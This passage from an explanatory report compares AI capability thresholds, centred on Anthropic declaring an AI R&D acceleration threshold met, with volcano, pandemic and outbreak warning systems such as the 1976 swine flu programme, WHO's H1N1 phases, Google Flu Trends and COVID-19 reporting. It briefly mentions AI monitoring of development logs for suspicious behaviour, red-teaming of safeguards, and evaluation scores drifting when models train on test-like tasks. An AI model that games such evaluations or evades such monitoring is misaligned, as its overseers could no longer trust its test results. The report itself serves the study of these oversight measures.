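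Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The declaration appeared in a revised S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how one paragraph of it changed:

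| Filing | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in fact failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said the decision reflected its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The decision is compatible with that report because it concerned where the company's research is heading, not just a single model.

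It makes sense for a threshold to allow for expected acceleration in AI progress, because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it. A company that waits for the scores will respond late. Waiting for observed acceleration would be like using a volcano alert scale with no level before "eruption in progress".

The observed figure was also very close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, so deciding whether the threshold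 had been met was a matter of judgement.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the forecast behind the November decision. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help competitors speed up.

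The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy lists the measures it plans at this point, including ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these requires a pause. Another planned measure is a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already completed a version of this in October, for its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

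### Checking whether a level was right

Winson and colleagues could judge alert levels against outcomes because anyone can see whether a volcano erupted. Nobody could do the same study for capability thresholds. If a developer adds safeguards to a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried to attack, or the model may never have been dangerous.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes tests tied to thresholds as "tripwires rather than forecasts". A developer only has to notice a dangerous ability and do what it promised, without predicting when the ability will arrive, which is an advantage over volcano forecasting. But a tripwire works only if people can tell when it has been crossed, and Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way to confirm this for AI thresholds, which also differ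 a great deal between developers.

Some thresholds are easier to check than others. Testers can run a repeatable experiment to see whether a model can break into a certain kind of network. They will find it much harder to judge whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, because that depends on what the novice could have done without it. Anthropic's research threshold is harder still, because they must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

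An alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself. In US aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but finds estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. It suggests that companies use risk limits to help choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Relying mainly on risk limits may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

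### Who decides, and under what pressure

Volcanologists set the alert level, and officials decide how to respond. This division is never complete, as Sinabung shows, and at Ruiz it let each side leave the decision to the other. But it also means a scientist who raises the level does not have to find $40 million for an evacuation.

AI developers assess the risk and decide how to respond within the same company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as risky. One advantage over volcano warnings is that the people who receive the warning can stop the hazard, but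 they also stand to lose the most revenue if they do.

Observatories worry about tourism and public alarm, while an AI company has to consider its sales, investors and rivals. How strongly these concerns discourage a declaration that a threshold has been met depends on what the threshold triggers. Anthropic's research threshold requires no pause, so the company gave up fairly little by declaring it met, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk early. If the same declaration had stopped development for six months, waiting for better evidence would have been much more tempting. A demanding response makes a threshold more protective once a company declares it met, but also makes the company slower to declare it.

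### Lowering and rewriting the scale

Observatories lower the alert level when a volcano calms down, though at Pinatubo they did so only after a waiting period. An AI model that can help make a weapon keeps that ability, and if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, nobody can withdraw the model. Developers can reduce the risk with better safeguards, but the threshold stays crossed. Anthropic's research threshold is an exception because it concerns a rate of progress, which could fall.

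A developer can also decide that a threshold was too low. In 2023 Anthropic set one for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later it decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing.

Observatories and health agencies also revise their scales. Japan relabelled level 1 after the Ontake eruption, PHIVOLCS rewrote its time limits after Pinatubo, and the World Health Organization issued new pandemic phases in 2009, the same year it had to use them. But none of these bodies profits from the hazard, whereas an AI developer that rewrites a threshold is changing a rule for its own product, sometimes as that product approaches the threshold.

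Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind four versions of its framework since May 2024. In July 2026 Anthropic made its research threshold harder to meet by no longer counting a steady or slowing rate of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later the company still declared that the threshold had been met.

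The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is built mainly on flexibility. Anthropic would answer that a promise it could keep only by falling behind would not have made the world safer. Even if that is true, a commitment that lapses when competition intensifies protects least when the pressure on safety is greatest.

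### Outside assessments of the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points by not doing what a competitor already does.

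All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker over time without a clear reason. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes and explains them.

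The researchers graded only what companies had written, so a company's actual practices could be better or worse than its grade suggests. The criteria came from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, which makes low scores less surprising. The assessment also came out before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% may no longer apply.

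## False alarms in disease surveillance: swine flu in 1976, H1N1 in 2009 and Google Flu Trends

In March 1976, the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu virus that had killed one soldier. The pandemic it feared never came. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic was much milder than many people expected when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared its highest alert phase. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from internet searches, reported far too much flu for two years when there was no pandemic.

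### Fort Dix and the chance of a pandemic

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. About 19,000 people were on the base, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks disease, identified a swine flu virus in four of the sick, including the recruit who died.

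Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 were unlikely to have antibodies to it. But in a month of searching, investigators found only 13 sick soldiers and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits. They found no spread between people outside the base.

The fullest account of what followed comes from Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, interviewed the participants at the request of the next health secretary. They show how the estimated chance of a pandemic changed as it passed up the government:

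| Date in 1976 | Who | The chance as they put it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CDC's advisory committee on vaccines | Most members privately thought 2 to 20%, but they did not discuss numbers |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of CDC, in a memo for his superiors | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a senior health official, when the health secretary asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
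| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | Projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown seriousness |

No new outbreak explains this change. The officials had also merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. If each had a 2% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be only 1 in 2,500. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that nobody at the committee meeting equated the new virus with the 1918 one, though the news media speculated widely about the connection.

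Mathews later explained that any probability above zero was enough, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had seemed too small to bother with. Ford wanted to hear from scientists, so on 24 March he asked a group of them for a show of hands, and all of them raised their hands. Nobody spoke when he asked for objections, although one expert later regretted not advising him to wait. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

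Even a very small chance of a pandemic can justify preparing for one. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million people, a 1-in-2,500 chance of it means 400 deaths on average. A vaccine that prevented them all for $135 million would have cost about $340,000 per life saved. If the chances of spread and severity were each 20%, the cost would have been about $3,400 per life. Antibiotics would have reduced the deaths and no vaccine is perfect, but there was still a good case for having one ready, though a weaker case for injecting it into healthy people before the virus reappeared.

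### Making the vaccine and giving it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed a decision within about two weeks to secure enough eggs. This deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but in his memo Sencer presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single "go or no go" choice. *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, argues that the government could and should have decided on them separately.

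Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had suggested something similar when he asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and the committee never answered it.

The arguments against stockpiling the vaccine were serious. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, while the virus causes illness within days and airline passengers can carry it across the country. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had strongly favoured immediate vaccination, still defended it thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006). Officials also feared public criticism if Americans died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

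The campaign's pace supports the worry about speed. In one of its busiest weeks it reached 6.4 million people, and at that rate vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have taken 33 weeks. But a real outbreak would have made people more willing to get the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that a second outbreak of an agreed size could have triggered mass vaccination automatically. Some sceptical state officials told them their states could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of such an outbreak, though this was easy to say afterwards.

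The programme also had no planned review points. In July, with no new cases, Ford's advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. An "unknown" probability can't fall with new evidence, so Ford had no stated grounds for changing course. Congress's audit office later recommended formal reviews at set points. Sencer replied that the government had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that at most the December review counted, because nobody had written down the assumptions for a review to check.

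Several of those assumptions proved wrong. Officials had expected ordinary contracts to cover liability, but insurers balked and Congress had to pass a special law. Children turned out to need two doses of one type of vaccine, and there was enough of it for only one child in twelve.

### The vaccination campaign and its end

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died after getting the vaccine at the same clinic, and nine states paused their programmes. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign at CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day. So if a million people of that age get a vaccine, 100 to 120 will die within a day by coincidence. CDC had expected such deaths but had not warned the public about them, partly because it feared putting people off. The states resumed vaccination, but polls showed that fewer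 people intended to take part.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis. CDC at first showed no interest in a single case. Denton Peterson, a state official, searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. More cases soon appeared in three states, and a quick survey of neurologists suggested that vaccinated people were at higher risk. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and only one person that autumn had caught swine flu without direct contact with pigs.

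By January, CDC's data suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about eleven times more likely. The added risk was small, about 1 in 105,000, with a 1-in-2-million risk of death. Vaccinating everyone would have caused roughly 2,000 cases and 100 deaths. That might have been acceptable in March, when even the lowest estimate of the chance of a pandemic implied 400 flu deaths on average. But if nine quiet months had cut that chance to a tenth, the vaccine would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knew the vaccine's risk in March, which is another reason to delay the decision to vaccinate.

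### H1N1 in 2009: a scale that measured spread

Fineberg later chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's response to the next swine flu, a new H1N1 virus that appeared in Mexico and California in early 2009. WHO had a scale of six pandemic phases. The lower phases covered viruses found mainly in animals, and the higher ones described how far a virus had spread among people.

| Date in 2009 | Phase | Situation |
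|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 3 | Outbreaks in Mexico and cases in the United States. WHO declares an international health emergency but leaves the phase unchanged |
| 27 April | 4 | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom too. WHO's advisers judge containment impossible |
| 29 April | 5 | Spread between people in two countries of one WHO region |
| 11 June | 6 | Established spread in at least two regions, with more than 26,000 confirmed cases in 73 countries |

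None of these phases measured how ill people became. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told reporters shortly before the move to phase 6 that it would mean wider spread, not more severe disease. On 11 June the Director-General, Margaret Chan, said she expected a moderate pandemic and that most patients were recovering fully. By August 2010 laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, though the true number may be much higher because many people died without being tested.

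WHO had to explain its decisions to people who ordinarily took the word "pandemic" to imply severe disease. One of its web pages had said that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO then changed the wording without notice. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that WHO was accused of removing severity from its guidelines and denied it. Other critics suspected that WHO had rushed to declare phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers, because the declaration activated some governments' advance orders.

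The review committee rejected this charge in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no sign of commercial influence in its interviews or in WHO's internal documents, and concluded that WHO had delayed phase 6 until the spread was undeniable. It also argued that critics should judge WHO on what it knew at the time. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009, US presidential advisers described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the eventual toll.

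This is a good defence of the early preparations, since countries had to order vaccine while the severity was still uncertain, but a weaker one of WHO's communication, which the committee itself criticised. WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, although five of them and an outside adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. It also stopped its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6. The committee found no improper influence, but that doesn't prove there was none, and the secrecy made even an honest decision look suspicious.

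Phase 6 was correct by WHO's definition, much as Level 5 at Pinatubo was literally correct even though PHIVOLCS declared it too early. But governments had tied expensive responses to a scale that measured how far a virus had spread and not how severe it was. The committee recommended fewer phases, perhaps only "baseline", "alert" and "pandemic". It also wanted WHO to measure the severity of every flu epidemic, so that health agencies would have practice before the next pandemic. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition, and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

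### Google Flu Trends and proxy drift

CDC counts how many visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, but its figures usually arrive about two weeks late. Starting in 2008, Google tried to provide faster estimates using searches, since people who feel ill often look up symptoms and remedies. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from CDC and built their model on the 45 terms that fitted best.

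The early estimates followed CDC's figures closely, but some of the fit was accidental. If one unrelated search term in a million happened to rise and fall with the flu, 50 million terms would include 50 such coincidences, more than Google needed. The engineers removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, which is played during the flu season. But the model still partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it completely missed H1N1, which spread outside the normal flu season in 2009.

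Google updated the model that year, and it later began to overestimate flu instead of underestimating it. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of visits for flu-like illness was more than double CDC's figure. Projecting forward from CDC's three-week-old data would have been more accurate.

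Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the two years of overestimates than alarming news about flu, which may have led healthy people to search but can't easily explain errors that lasted so long. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Suppose 100 flu searches used to correspond to 1,000 visits to a doctor. If the new suggestions make each ill person search twice as often, the model will estimate 2,000 visits when there are still only 1,000. Outsiders could not test this explanation fully, because Google never published its list of search terms.

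A proxy drifts when its relationship to the thing it stands for changes. Comparing Flu Trends' estimates with a direct measurement revealed this problem, which collecting more searches would not have done, because they would all have had the same bias. Combining Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures and regularly recalibrating it would have cut its average error by about half. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who analysed the failure, stress that such problems are not inherent in large data sets.

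AI capability evaluations can drift in the same way when developers train their models on tasks that resemble the tests. Testers would notice the drift only if they compared the scores with results from more realistic trials.

### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings provide much of the evidence on the "cry wolf" effect, the idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The US National Weather Service issues many tornado warnings and records whether a tornado followed. About 74% were false alarms over a five-year period, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

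In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornado deaths and injuries in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. According to Trainor and colleagues, Simmons and Sutter's research showed that high false-alarm rates made casualties 29 to 40% more likely. But casualties are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings. Regions with many false alarms may also have weaker buildings or more tornadoes at night.

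Trainor and colleagues instead asked people, within a month of severe weather, what they had actually done. A county's false-alarm rate helped to predict whether its residents took protective action but, oddly, not how common they thought false alarms were. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires, but residents who see one pass through the next county may think the warning was right.

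Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had also mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can control how often a warning is wrong. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions against bad weather, though the participants did not face a real storm. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and followed warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

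False alarms probably weaken the response to some warnings, but the effect is too inconsistent to justify holding back an otherwise worthwhile warning. The tornado studies are also of little use for judging the effect of rare and disruptive alarms. Sheltering from a tornado may take less than an hour, whereas the evacuees on Guadeloupe were away for months. Neustadt and Fineberg guessed that the swine flu programme had little effect on general public attitudes, but they admitted that nobody had good information.

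### Limiting the cost of a false alarm

Agencies can commit in stages to reduce the damage from false alarms without waiting for certainty. They immediately do only what cannot wait, and state in advance what evidence would make them take the next step or stop. In 1976 this would have meant ordering the vaccine in March and giving it only after an agreed trigger. This would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the original $134 million estimate. The main benefit would have been fewer cases of paralysis and less damage to CDC's credibility. Each stage takes time, so staging works only if the remaining steps fit within the lead time.

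Stating probabilities makes it easier to decide when to move between stages. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why, and both can revise their figures when months pass without a case. Many of the doctors involved in 1976 thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a judgement and feared that the public would misunderstand them. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that this fear was exaggerated, at least for weather warnings. When experts still refuse to give a number, officials can ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would change the plan.

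An agency that stands down should also publish its reasons. The Weather Service has no regular way to tell people that a tornado warning proved false, or why, so they have to work it out themselves. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) says agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust by being open.

Joseph Califano, the health secretary who commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg, tried this in February 1977. Another flu strain had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the suspended swine flu vaccine. Califano brought in experts from outside the flu establishment and had them discuss the evidence at a meeting open to the public and the press. He then released the combined vaccine for high-risk groups.

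News that Califano was replacing Sencer broke on the day of that meeting. Califano said the agency needed new leadership after ten years, but many people in public health saw the dismissal as punishment for the swine flu programme. One leading epidemiologist complained that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Officials who believe this have a reason to keep quiet about the next ambiguous outbreak.

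## Who reports an outbreak: SARS, the International Health Regulations and COVID-19

In 1976 the US government announced its own outbreak and prepared for a pandemic that never came, but other governments have kept quiet about outbreaks that spread. A state with an outbreak is a hazard owner, meaning it controls the source of the danger and usually holds the first evidence of it. The binding International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to share that evidence with WHO. WHO's members rewrote the regulations after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, in which the first official report came months late, and COVID-19 tested the new version.

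### Why a state may keep quiet

A country that reports a dangerous outbreak can lose tourists and export sales within days. It may get medicines and expert help in return, but much of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare their hospitals and look for cases.

Suppose that other countries' restrictions would cost a state $1 billion (C), and that reporting would bring it $200 million worth of help and earlier control (A). If the state hides the outbreak, there is a probability q that others find out anyway. It then suffers the same restrictions and loses another $100 million because people no longer trust it (R). Reporting costs the state C − A, and hiding costs it q(C + R) on average. Reporting is therefore the cheaper course only when

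q > (C − A) / (C + R).

With these numbers, the state gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above about 73%. An early report might save the rest of the world $10 billion, but the formula omits this because the reporting state receives none of it. Raising the help to $500 million would lower the threshold to about 45%. The formula also omits the many outbreaks that die out by themselves. A government that expects an outbreak to die out will think discovery unlikely, so it will be even more tempted to wait.

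Meningitis reporting in Africa provides some evidence that governments respond to such incentives. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. Many of these travellers could not afford the vaccine, which cost $55. So for several years, reporting meningitis mainly caused trouble for a country's pilgrims. Reporting also began to bring a benefit in 1996, when an international programme started supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

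*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting any meningitis each year, relative to the earlier trend. Once the vaccine programme started, about 6% more countries reported cases each year. Neither policy applied to measles, and measles reports showed no similar changes. The fall in meningitis reporting under the Saudi rules was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

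The vaccine programme also introduced a standard reporting method, which may explain part of the rise. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the fall under the Saudi rules was only weakly significant. The evidence that rewards increase reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it.

Some states report late because they lack the capacity to report sooner. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, and about 36% said the same of fear of economic damage. The respondents were volunteers, so these shares are only a rough guide. But *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study which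 found that countries more exposed to trade or travel barriers reported later, even when the study controlled for their ability to detect outbreaks.

### How SARS became known

The first known case of SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, occurred in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. By 27 November, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system that searches news reports for signs of disease, had picked up Chinese reports of a flu-like illness.

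Accounts differ on what this achieved. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* credits GPHIN with alerting the authorities, while *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women* reports that nobody translated the articles. The chronology in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, by the WHO officials Heymann and Rodier (2004), suggests that the alert did get through, but as news of influenza. WHO asked China for information on 5 and 11 December, and China replied on 12 December with detailed influenza data. Laboratories had found ordinary influenza B in all but one of 23 virus samples, and the number of cases was normal for the season.

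WHO found China's answer reassuring. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had probably had two outbreaks at once, one of influenza and one of SARS. China's answer may have been accurate about the influenza outbreak, but it missed SARS. The failure was in identification, deciding what kind of event it was, rather than in detection.

On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The next day China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths, and on 12 February it said the outbreak was coming under control. The outbreak was real, though by the official count the email had greatly exaggerated the deaths. The email may not have prompted the ministry's report, since Guangdong had already told the central government about the outbreak on 8 February, according to *China's Engagement with Global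 Health Diplomacy*.

China then obstructed WHO investigators trying to enter the country. Scientists learned more once people fell ill in Hong Kong and Hanoi, where WHO's partners could examine them and collect specimens. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, recognised that a new infectious agent was probably causing the pneumonia and notified WHO. He caught the disease and died. WHO issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March, almost four months after the first known case. Isolating patients, tracing their contacts and issuing travel advice stopped the epidemic by July, after more than 8,000 probable cases and 900 deaths.

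### What the 2005 regulations require

WHO used unofficial sources well before SARS. GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. In May 2003, health ministers endorsed the way WHO's network had gathered information about SARS, and two years later the revised regulations gave this practice a legal basis.

The regulations also tell states what to report. A decision instrument in Annex 2 asks four questions about an event:

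- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. It must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human flu caused by a new subtype. The last question is awkward for governments because it makes them more likely to have to report an event when reporting is likely to be expensive.

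National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so a state can take three days and still comply. That doesn't include the time a village clinic or city health office takes to tell the capital.

WHO may also act on reports from newspapers, other governments or anyone else. It must first ask the affected state to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If WHO thinks the event may be an international emergency, it must offer to help assess the risk. If the state refuses, WHO may tell other states what it knows when the danger is great enough, but it has no right to send investigators without the state's agreement.

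The rules also restrict what WHO can publish about an outbreak. Once WHO has confirmed international spread, for example, it can share a state's information with all other states. It can then publish the information if the event is already public knowledge and people need an authoritative account. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* therefore overstates the restriction when it says that WHO cannot publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval.

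The Director-General can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's highest alarm under the 2005 rules, even if the affected state disagrees. The Director-General must consult the state and consider the advice of an emergency committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision.

The unofficial route requires a lot of filtering. In an average month, WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information, finds 1,000 relevant signals and identifies 35 new events, according to *IHR Operational Processes*, a presentation by Hamblion, the head of WHO's unit for this work. WHO posts about ten notices on a confidential website for governments and publishes about five. Only about one signal in 29 leads to a new event, so a government that closed its borders at every signal would nearly always be reacting to a false alarm. Verification removes most of these false alarms,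 but it depends on the affected state's answer. In 2022, 66% of replies came within 24 to 48 hours, although the regulations allow only 24.

### COVID-19: from the first sample to the declaration

In May 2020, WHO's member states called for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The resulting panel, whose co-chair was Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, interviewed officials and studied WHO's internal documents. Its chronology is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021):

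| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | A Chinese business publication reports on one of the notices, and WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO asks for information, then formally requests verification. China describes 44 cases |
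| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments and publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 11 January | The genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people. WHO's first mission arrives in Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend declaring an emergency |
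| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the media reports and emailed WHO to ask about them. ProMED, an online service that collects news of outbreaks, posted a machine translation of the Chinese article, and WHO's scanning system found it. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan that described 27 cases. None of these was a notification from China's national government. The three routes show how fast open-source detection had become since SARS, but all of them depended on something the Wuhan health commission had written.

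The slowest step was finding out how dangerous the disease was. WHO learned of the outbreak in a day, but China took another 20 days to confirm publicly that people were infecting each other. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, nine days before a sequence from a Shanghai laboratory became public. An Associated Press investigation, described by Medical Xpress (2021), found that WHO praised China in public while its officials complained privately that China was stalling on the sequence and other data.

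The Panel doesn't accuse China of stalling, but it had said it did not intend to assign blame, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The regulations may help explain why WHO praised China publicly. WHO needed China's permission to visit Wuhan, and an open quarrel could have delayed the visit further.

The Panel praises the doctors in Wuhan for spotting the unusual cases and concludes that the international alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people. The Panel thinks WHO could also have told governments to assume that it did until the evidence showed otherwise. It also thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one.

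Declaring the emergency eight days earlier would have helped the few governments that were ready to act on it, but it probably would not have changed what the rest did. Most governments did little after the declaration, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Many acted only in March, after WHO had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic and their own hospitals were filling up. The Panel explains that they did not appreciate the threat and that "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. Colombian officials had made a similar choice before the Ruiz eruption.

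### Travel bans after a warning

When WHO declared the emergency, its committee recommended no travel restrictions, but WHO's recommendations are not binding on states. The next day, President Trump suspended entry to the United States for most foreigners who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) records.

The clearest case of a country being penalised for candour came in November 2021. South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and their government reported it to WHO and the public within days. The United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and others quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories soon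 found Omicron in samples taken before most of the bans began, which showed that the variant had already spread beyond southern Africa.

The governments that imposed the bans had good reasons, since they knew little about the variant and even a week's delay might have given them time to vaccinate more people. By the cost-loss rule, each of them could have been right to act on its own. But other governments learned from the bans what to expect if they report early. In the example above, doubling the cost of restrictions to $2 billion raises the required chance of discovery from 73% to about 86%.

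South Africa reported despite this incentive, so governments don't decide whether to report only by calculating costs. Its scientists worked openly and had professional reasons to publish. A system that relies on such scientists will still work best in countries where officials can't silence them.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

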